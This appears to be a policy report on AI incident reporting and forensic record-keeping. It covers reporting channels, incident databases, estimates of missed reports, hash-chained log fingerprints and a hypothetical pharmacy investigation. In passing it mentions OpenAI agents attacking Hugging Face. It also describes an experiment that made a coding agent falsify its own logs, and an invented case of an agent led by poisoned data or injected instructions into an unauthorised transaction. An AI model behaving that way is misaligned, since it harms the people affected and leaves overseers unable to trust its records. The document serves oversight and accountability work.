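People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% figure, which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated from hundreds of thousands of incidents between 2020 and 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*.

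The finding supports outside reporting less strongly than it seems. The "people" include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may since have improved. Most of the severe incidents were slow responses or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output. But Chen and colleagues note that users often spotted the bad output, the kind of failure most likely to mislead or injure someone.

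Each group of outsiders sees only part of what happens:

| Who reports | What they can notice | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their families | Bad answers, and what happened afterwards | The model version, or whether other users had the same problem |
| Deployers, such as hospitals | Harm to their own patients or customers | Failures at other deployers, and changes the provider made |
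| A provider's employees | Near misses in testing, and incidents that managers did not report | What happened to people after they used the product |
| Researchers and journalists | Flaws they can reproduce, and cases that people bring to them | Private conversations and undramatic failures |

People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product. They told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A bank customer who gets harmful advice from the bank's AI assistant will probably complain to the bank. A government complaints website would miss most such cases unless the bank had to pass them on.

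Complaining to the AI company itself isn't always easy. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found explicit reporting channels in six, though the other five may have channels that their policies don't mention.

### Proposals for official channels

The best-known proposal comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want governments to combine three kinds of reporting to an independent body:

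- **Mandatory:** organisations must report certain incidents.
- **Voluntary:** companies and professionals may report incidents that the law does not cover.
- **Citizen:** members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they experience or discover.

All three would use the same minimum set of facts, and each sector could add its own questions.

Dixon and Frase argue that voluntary reporting fails on its own. New York's compulsory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system concentrated on deaths and severe harm, but that difference alone can hardly explain a gap of more than sixty to one. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, asked Congress to create a voluntary national hub, and the hospital figures are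 a reason to doubt that companies would use it much. The hub might receive more reports from others. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published the memo, would open it to anyone with a stake in AI and accept reports of hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

Compulsory reporting, by contrast, covers only what the law defines as an incident. A death after conversations with a chatbot falls outside California's definition, so a family's report may be the only one the state receives.

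Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail. They conclude that a single system can rarely both help an industry learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. They propose separate systems. An AI company's engineers could report near misses in confidence to a body with no power to punish, as pilots do to NASA, and the public could complain to a regulator that can investigate and impose penalties.

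The confidential system may be harder to establish than a complaints system for the public, which doesn't need the companies' agreement. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim expect similar reluctance from AI developers, which compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run such a system.

Separate reporting systems can confuse the people who use them. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center as a simpler model. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each to the right agency. An AI version could send reports of wrong diagnoses to the FDA and reports of car crashes to NHTSA. Bommasani and colleagues expect existing regulators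 to be able to deal with some of the risks that AI incident reports uncover.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has worked on a common form for reporting AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing frameworks and cut them to 29, mostly keeping those that appeared in at least three of the four. Seven of the 29 are mandatory. They want anyone to be able to report an incident, and each country to decide how to respond.

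Asking everyone the same questions would make it much easier to recognise when two databases contain the same incident. But some people may not be able to answer them all. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's form invites details of failures in the data, the model and the wider system, which a patient or bank customer could hardly supply. They also found little research on how to help people without technical knowledge report incidents.

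### Public incident databases

While governments consider these proposals, private groups already collect reports. Volunteers and staff at the AI Incident Database review news stories that the public submits and group stories about the same event into one entry. The database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. Editors at the AIAAIC Repository, another collection, judge each submission on its relevance, impact, credibility and volume. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans news sites automatically, and in 2025 the OECD planned to let people submit incidents too.

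These databases are free to search and no provider controls them, but they consist mostly of incidents that journalists found interesting. Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, not industry or government.

Some database entries can also mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 public incidents and companies' disclosures, warns its researchers not to copy the databases' descriptions of a system's purpose, because in cases of misuse these often give the misuser's aim. A voice-cloning tool that criminals used for fraud might then look like a product designed for fraud.

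Driverless cars are one of the few cases where such a database can be checked against compulsory reports, because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database added at most four driverless car incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

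The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, which also included Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes in other states. But it shows that a lack of news coverage in a given month is weak evidence that there were few collisions.

### Counting incidents like cases of a disease

Abraham and colleagues propose treating AI incident counts as health agencies treat counts of infections. During an epidemic, officials know that many cases are missing and others arrive late, but they still have to decide whether the disease is spreading. The proposed method for AI makes three corrections:

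1. Estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear, based on past delays.
2. Divide the count by the amount of use, such as miles driven.
3. Allow for bursts of publicity, for example by using data on internet searches.

Experts then place each type of incident in one of six phases: no known cases, rare cases, rapid growth, persistent and out of control, persistent but contained, and rare because safeguards work. The phase helps determine the response. For example, a regulator might only monitor a rare failure but order audits when one is spreading quickly.

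The second correction matters most. The number of driverless car incidents in the database for California stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while companies drove many more miles. Incidents per million miles therefore appeared to fall, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody has a comparable measure of use for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Abraham and colleagues relied on the number of "stars" given to deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A star shows that somebody liked or bookmarked a project, not how many fakes it produced. The researchers concluded that deepfakes had become a persistent problem in March 2022. Under their own six-phase rules, the problem counted as contained, but they called it uncontrolled because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They may be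 right, but the label reflects their judgement as much as the data.

The method is better for deciding where to investigate than for judging how safe a product is. It can correct for delay, use and publicity, but not for incidents that never become public. Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments support outside databases, which they could use to check companies' reports. Comparing two such sources sometimes makes it possible to estimate how many incidents both missed.

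### Estimating the missing reports from two channels

In a hypothetical example, a provider reports 200 incidents to a regulator in a year. Users, deployers and other outsiders report 150, including 30 that the provider also reported.

The provider filed 30 of the outsiders' 150 incidents, or 20%. If those 150 are typical of all incidents, the provider probably filed about 20% of the total as well. Its 200 reports would then be a fifth of the total:

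200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The regulator knows of 320 different incidents (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 went unreported. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many in the next catch have marks.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Both channels cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
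- Every report describes a real incident.
- The regulator correctly recognises which reports describe the same one.
- An incident that the provider files is no more or less likely than any other to reach the outsiders.

Even if all four hold, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 700 to 1,250.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because a death that makes the news is likely to reach both channels, while a subtly wrong answer may reach neither. Suppose there really are 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are conspicuous:

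| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Provider files | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Outsiders file | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Filed by both | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 900 | 500 |

The provider and the outsiders file as many reports as before, but now 60 incidents appear in both sets. The formula gives 500 incidents instead of 1,000, so the provider appears to have reported 40% of them when it reported only 20%. Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately gives the right answer, so a regulator should sort incidents by severity and publicity before applying the formula. This helps only if the categories capture most of what makes an incident easy to notice.

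Copied reports cause the same error. The EU's Code of Practice makes its signatories check the news and public databases, so they will learn of some of the incidents they report from outsiders. The regulator should therefore ask when and how each reporter learned of the incident, and leave copied reports out of the calculation.

The estimate can also be too high. A provider's filters may catch one kind of failure while users mostly notice another, so few incidents appear in both sets. Failing to match reports of the same incident has the same effect. If the regulator recognised only 15 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 2,000, making the provider look more negligent than it was.

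Matching reports from many sources is feasible. Wei and Heim describe how the FAA collects reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. Most come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. One study estimated that the FAA was receiving reports of 91% of collisions involving commercial aircraft. But a bird strike is much more clear-cut than a harmful conversation, so AI incidents will be harder to match.

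### What outsiders need

Matching would be much easier if reporters could identify the exact model. Sidhu and colleagues include the model's name and version in their proposed reporting form, but a customer using a bank's assistant may not even know which company made it. Providers could give each conversation a short code that identifies the model version and the time, and require deployers to display it. Users could then copy the code into a report or press a button to add it. Investigators would still need the raw logs to find out what happened inside the system.

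The regulator should also give each incident a number. Under Sidhu and colleagues' proposal, whoever receives the first report assigns the number, and the reporter quotes it in any updates. If the regulator later matched a family's report with the provider's, it could link both to the same number. It would need a rule for counting repeated failures, since according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has settled whether the same fault in many conversations is one incident or many. If a provider filed 500 identical errors as one incident and users filed them one by one, their incident counts could not be compared fairly.

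Many people will not report without protection from retaliation. An engineer may fear dismissal, and a hospital may fear damaging its relationship with a supplier it depends on. Wei and Heim found that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous, and anonymity makes it hard to ask follow-up questions. A confidential system, in which the regulator knows the reporter's name but keeps it from the company, is usually a better compromise. It still needs a law that penalises retaliation, because a company can often guess who reported.

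Some reporters also worry about being sued. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. A law could protect the report but leave the underlying medical records and chat logs available to the injured person, so that no one could hide evidence by reporting an incident.

Outsiders need usage figures to turn complaint counts into rates, and usually only the provider has those figures. A monthly count of conversations for each model version and country would be enough for many purposes and would reveal nothing about individual users.

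### Duplicate, mistaken and malicious reports

Companies could reasonably object that an open channel will fill with bad reports. Duplicates are the easiest of these to handle, because software can group reports that have the same conversation code, or a similar date, product and description, and a person can check the uncertain matches. The regulator should keep every report in the group, since a second account may include details missing from the first.

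Mistaken reports are harder to sort because an honest user may blame the AI for something it did not cause. Sidhu and colleagues' form helps by having reporters mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The regulator could mark each report as unverified until someone has checked it, and give the provider a fixed time to respond. If the provider denies the report, the denial should appear beside it and not replace it, because otherwise the provider would again control the account of what happened.

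Malicious reports may become the biggest problem, since a competitor or a political campaign could use AI to write thousands of them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends filters that pick out informative reports and prevent floods of spurious ones. One possible filter is to check the conversation code, which the regulator could verify without asking the provider if the provider had digitally signed it at the time of the conversation. A valid code would prove that the conversation happened but not that it hurt anyone.

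But the regulator should not reject a report just because it lacks a code. Suzanne Adams's family could not have supplied one, because the conversations with ChatGPT belonged to the man who killed her. People harmed by a model running on someone else's computer may have no code either. Staff could read every report of a death or serious injury, with or without a code, and use the codes to help rank the rest. As with the da Vinci, they should also label reports that follow a lawsuit or news story.

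For minor incidents, the regulator could investigate a random sample to learn how many reports are wrong and correct the estimate of missing reports. In the first invented example, suppose that 50 of the outsiders' 150 reports were mistaken and that all 30 shared incidents were real. The estimated total would fall from 1,000 to about 667, and the provider's share would rise from 20% to 30%. Providers would then have a good reason to want outside reports checked properly, because mistaken ones make the providers' own reporting look less complete than it is.

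## Who should hold the data needed to diagnose AI failures

Outsiders can alert a regulator that something went wrong, but finding the cause often takes records from more than one company. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives an invented example in which a financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have tampered with the training data, planted a false document in the firm's files or hidden instructions in a message the agent read. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on payments.

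The firm has the prompts, the documents and a record of what the agent did, but it can't look inside the model. The provider can test the model and its training data. A regulator without either company's records can only question the system and study its answers.

### Six ways to keep the records

| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can alter or delete it | Main cost | What it would miss |
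|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps its logs under a preservation duty | Provider, and anyone it or a court lets in | Provider, though this would break the law | Storage | Harm that comes to light after the duty ends, and records the provider loses |
| Deployer keeps its own copy | Deployer | Deployer | Storage and security at thousands of organisations | Model settings, filter results, and the same failure at other deployers |
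| Users have a right to their records | User, and anyone the user shows | User can alter the copy, and provider the original | Answering requests and checking identities | Harm to other people, and whatever the user's screen never showed |
| Independent custodian holds a sealed copy | Nobody, until someone with authority unseals it | Custodian could delete it | A second secure store | Records the provider never sent |
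| Regulator receives a continuous feed | Regulator and provider | Each controls its own copy | Staff, computers and users' privacy | Harm that appears only elsewhere, such as in medical records |
| Investigator gets access on demand | Investigator, for one incident | Provider, until the investigator takes a copy | Expert staff | Incidents nobody reports, and data deleted before the demand |

Leaving the logs with the provider is the cheapest option because they are already there, and courts and legislators have tried it. A US judge made OpenAI keep deleted chats for several months in 2025, and the EU's six-month log retention rule for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Two members of Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers report certain incidents and preserve forensic records (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers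 introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The draft text would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, which are automatic readings from the running system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). This would help in a continuing crisis, but it would not recover chats the company had already deleted.

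Including the weights is a good idea because an investigator may need to run the same model again. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep technical documents for ten years and logs for six months, but neither rule requires them to keep the exact model version available to run.

A deployer that keeps its own logs still has evidence if the provider loses or edits its copy. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* advises companies to log prompts and the model's actions, and to include evidence-preservation duties in supplier contracts. Such logs can vary greatly in quality. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether a log contains full content or only metadata, whether it identifies any outside model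 that contributed to an answer, and who can read or export it. A metadata-only log might show that a bank's assistant called a model at 14:02, but not what it told the customer. The deployer may also be at fault, which would give it a motive to destroy the log.

A legal right for users to download their records, as ChatGPT already lets them do, would help families such as the Raines, but not people who need someone else's chats, as Suzanne Adams's family did.

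Neither a sealed copy held by an independent custodian nor a continuous feed to a regulator has been tried for AI conversations, at least under the EU, California and New York laws. A feed would be very hard to use. If a provider handled 100 million conversations a week and officials read one in every 10,000, at five minutes each, they would need about 21 full-time readers and would still miss almost every harmful conversation. Software could search every conversation, but the government would be monitoring the private conversations of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

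A feed would also be least reliable when officials most needed it. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control deployed AI models and found that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. But those 15 are ready only if the deployer cooperates. A monthly feed of totals, such as the number of conversations and safety flags for each model version, would be much less intrusive.

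Aviation investigators have had access to evidence on demand for decades, but AI investigators have mostly needed the company's consent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access programmes in advance, either on their own premises or through a special connection with technical support. As an example, they cite the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

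The most practical combination is for the provider and the deployer to each keep their own records, and for investigators to have a legal right to copy them after an incident. An outside party then only needs to hold enough information to show whether either company has changed its records.

### How a fingerprint exposes a changed log

That information can be a short digital fingerprint of each batch of records. The method has four steps:

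1. At the end of each hour, the provider puts that hour's records through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the records.
2. The provider joins this code to the previous hour's fingerprint and hashes the two together. The result is the new fingerprint, which depends on every record so far.
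3. The provider sends the fingerprint to an outside party, which notes when it arrived. The records themselves stay with the provider.
4. Months later, an investigator obtains the records, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the fingerprint held outside.

In symbols, the fingerprint for hour *t* is R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), where H is the hash function, M_t is the code for that hour's records, R_{t−1} is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ means joining the two. Suppose someone at the provider later edits an answer in the 11:00 batch. With the codes shortened to four characters, the investigator might see this:

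| Batch | Fingerprint held outside | Fingerprint recalculated from the edited log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 11:00 | b904 | e613 |
| 12:00 | 2fa8 | 90d7 |

The mismatch begins at 11:00, so the investigator knows which batch to examine. The provider could recalculate its own copies of the later fingerprints to match the edited log, but it couldn't change the copies held outside the company.

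The investigator can check one conversation without seeing the rest of that hour's records. The provider hashes each record individually, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes in pairs until one code remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. In a batch of 1,024 records, ten other codes are enough to prove that a particular record was included. An outsider could work out a very short record by hashing every likely answer, such as "yes" and "no", and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

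In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a prototype for AI agents. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes to each action. In tests on mostly artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It stores its fingerprints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, for $2.30 per 100,000 actions.

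*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamping services and public logs as alternatives to a blockchain that may offer similar protection. It also explains that the fingerprints have to be stored outside the company because people who rely on a log the operator controls still have to trust the operator.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, uses the same general method across the internet, according to *NovaFabric* (2026). Whoever runs the outside log could still show different versions to different people. *NovaFabric* describes a defence in which several independent witnesses sign each fingerprint before anyone accepts it.

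### Records that nobody made

A fingerprint proves that a log hasn't changed since the provider lodged it, but the log could have been false or incomplete from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Aider, a program that lets an AI model write computer code. The researchers made Aider falsify its own log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserting a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

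Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran another coding program, SWE-agent, unmodified. If the model sent several commands at once, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single command and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs looked complete, but 19 of 28 runs in one set had gaps like this.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they kept a second record of the messages passing between the program and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Of the AI models that read the altered logs without the second record, the best noticed about half of the changes. Dai and colleagues also had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent programs, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the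 program.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the value and limits of a second record with an invented case. A firm's AI agent has a signed log that lists three emails with attachments and passes every check. The firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four such emails from the agent's account. An auditor can tell that the agent's log doesn't account for the fourth email, but not whether the agent sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

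With an online AI service, an investigator can check the deployer's log against the provider's. If a bank has recorded 5,000 calls to the model and the provider only 4,998, the investigator knows to look for the missing two. The comparison fails if both companies leave out the same call, or if the provider also supplies the software that writes the bank's log.

### Objections to outside custody

Privacy is the most serious objection, but storing only fingerprints outside the company largely resolves it until there is an incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each record with its own key, so an investigator looking into 3 events out of 1,000 receives 3 keys and can't open the other records. But they acknowledge that a court could order the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, which would open every record in it. A law would therefore have to limit what courts and police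 can demand, as well as what investigators can read.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as their system prompts and the rules behind their safety filters. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their recorder, partly because of concerns about intellectual property and privacy. Leaving it out would be a mistake for serious incidents, because METR learned why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely by reading the agents' reasoning. It would be better to let investigators read such material on the provider's premises and publish their conclusions without it. The investigators, not the company, should make the final decision about what to remove from the public report.

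Keeping a second copy of the data gives thieves another place to steal it from. This is a strong argument against sending every conversation to a custodian, but a much weaker one against sending only fingerprints, which would be almost worthless to a thief. If a custodian has to hold copies from a serious case, the company could encrypt them and split the key so that opening them takes any two of three parties, such as the company, the custodian and a court. A thief who broke into the custodian's computers would then get only unreadable files, and the company couldn't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate.

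Storage costs less than companies might suggest. Suppose a provider handles 100 million text conversations a week, averaging 20 kilobytes each. Thirty days of conversations would take up about 8.6 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies charge, one copy would cost less than $200 a month to store. AI agents that save a picture of every web page they visit need far more space. If agents performed ten million tasks a week, at 50 megabytes each, keeping the last 30 days of records would cost about $43,000 a month, and keeping the last six months would cost about $260,000 a month. A large provider could afford that, though securing and searching the data would cost extra. A small clinic would find even a modest system burdensome, so its supplier could build the logging into the product.

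Companies may also fear that candid records will help people sue them. The worry is reasonable for employees' opinions, since engineers who expect a lawyer to read their analysis may stop writing it down. It is less convincing for automatic logs, because no employee chooses the wording. As with incident reports, a law could protect statements made to investigators but not the underlying logs. It would also have to specify what a log must contain, because a company that feared lawsuits could otherwise record less.

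### When the provider keeps nothing

Zero data retention lets approved customers opt out of storage. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) explains that the ideal version handles each request separately and leaves the customer's system to store the conversation. This protects confidential material, but after an incident the provider has no stored data to preserve. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict limits on which customers qualify.

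Another solution would be to allow zero retention only if the deployer keeps the full record. The provider could keep a fingerprint of each exchange, along with the time, the model version and the filters' decision, but none of the text. If the deployer later produced a transcript, investigators could check it against the fingerprint. Contracts that promise to keep no trace of a customer's data would need an exception for these records.

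When a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers, only the hospital can keep the logs, but it could store fingerprints of them elsewhere in the same way. Investigators would have an advantage over those examining an online service, because the hospital has the model's weights and can run exactly the same version again. The hospital should also keep a fingerprint of the weights to prove which version it was using.

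Logging rules will not work against criminals who run models on their own machines, and a rule covering everyone who experiments with a model at home would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. A sensible law would apply only to organisations that use AI for risky purposes such as medicine or lending.

### Who could demand the data

Well-kept records are of little use to outsiders if nobody has the power to demand them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU makes providers of AI systems investigate incidents but has no specific rule requiring them to report what they find.

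In a Guardian article described in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena propose a US federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, examine AI systems and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, an investigation would begin only when an incident met clear criteria, and it would cover only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would lead so that companies didn't face several investigations at once.

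Congress has begun to consider something similar. A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). How much the board would add to voluntary reviews like METR's depends largely on whether it could demand a company's logs.

Other plans give outsiders access without creating an investigator. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes several:

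- In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can raise concerns about general-purpose models. This is already law, but the panel can't compel a company to give it access unless the European Commission steps in.
- Connecticut has authorised a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state can approve up to five independent organisations to assess AI models. They will judge whether models meet standards for reducing risk, which is different from investigating an incident.
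- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. The arrangement would be voluntary, and contracts would govern it.
- The Future Society, a non-profit, recommends a legal right of access to incident data.

The last proposal comes from a report on cross-border incidents, which the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) summarises. National investigators may be unable to obtain evidence held abroad. If a German hospital uses an American company's model, for example, a German official may be able to seize the hospital's log but not the provider's.

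Amodei's evaluators could be very useful because they would know a company's systems before anything went wrong. But a company could end its contract with evaluators who embarrassed it, so the evaluators can't replace an investigator who has legal powers.

### One incident under a combined design

A law could combine these ideas in four rules:

- The provider and the deployer each keep full records for 30 days, then delete them.
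- Every hour, each company lodges a fingerprint of its records with an outside service.
- A report from anyone, including a relative or an employee, automatically freezes the relevant records at both companies.
- Investigators can copy the frozen records but must keep them confidential.

No country appears to have tried this combination for AI, although each rule resembles something already in use. A pharmacy chain might have an assistant, built on another company's model, that handles 40,000 conversations a day. One of the chain's customers takes a blood thinner.

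| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:12 | The patient asks about a missed dose, and the assistant wrongly says to double the next one. |
| 3 March, 15:00 | Both companies lodge fingerprints of that hour's records. |
| 9 March | A hospital admits the patient with internal bleeding. |
| 20 March, 10:00 | The patient's daughter finds the conversation and reports it, giving the code that identifies it. |
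| 20 March, 10:05 | Both companies receive an automatic order to freeze their records, 13 days before they would have deleted the conversation. |
| 23 March | Investigators copy the records and check them against the fingerprints. |
| 31 March | Tests identify the probable cause. |
| 1 April | Investigators warn other companies that use the same model. |
| 18 June | Investigators publish their report. |

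The order covers the patient's conversation, the exact model version, the system prompt and the tool records. It also covers the assistant's 2,600 other conversations about the drug from the previous 30 days, about 0.2% of the conversations the pharmacy has stored. The order includes organisational records, such as design changes and who approved them, because Sidhu and colleagues argue for preserving these too.

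The fingerprints match, so neither company has edited its log since 15:00 on 3 March. To look for missing records, the investigators count the calls to the model in each log between 14:00 and 15:00 that day, and both logs contain 5,212.

Software then searches the 2,600 other conversations and finds 31 in which the assistant gave the same advice. The pharmacy contacts those customers at once. Investigators read the 31 conversations with the names removed and find that the pharmacy's drug-information tool had failed to respond in every one. The tool had failed in 135 of the 2,600 conversations, all of them after the provider introduced a new version of the model on 1 March.

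The pharmacy could now blame the new model, and the provider could blame the broken tool. To find out who is right, the investigators put the patient's question to each version of the model 200 times with the tool working and 200 times with it switched off. The table shows how often the model gave the dangerous advice:

| | Tool working | Tool switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
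| New version | 0 of 200 | 46 of 200 |

Both companies are partly right. The new version is much more likely to guess when it can't look up the answer, and the pharmacy let the assistant keep giving dosing advice while the tool was down. The investigators needed the provider's old and new models and the pharmacy's tool records to establish this. The provider can retrain the model, but the pharmacy can prevent further harm the same day by making the assistant refuse dosing questions whenever the tool fails.

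On 19 April, 30 days after the order, the freeze ends for the 2,569 conversations that turned out to be irrelevant, and both companies delete them. The automatic end date also limits the damage from false reports. Someone who maliciously filed one could make the companies store some data for an extra month, but couldn't read any of it.

The design would have worked much less well if the daughter had found the conversation on 20 April, because both companies would have deleted their copies on 2 April. The fingerprint could still prove that the conversation was genuine if the pharmacy's app had saved an exact copy on the patient's phone and the companies had kept the codes for that hour's batch. But the record of the tool's failure and the other 31 conversations would be gone.

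Keeping the pharmacy's records for six months would solve that problem, but a thief could then steal about 7.2 million stored conversations instead of 1.2 million. The longer period seems worth the risk for medical advice, where harm can take months to discover. For ordinary conversations, 30 days is a better default.
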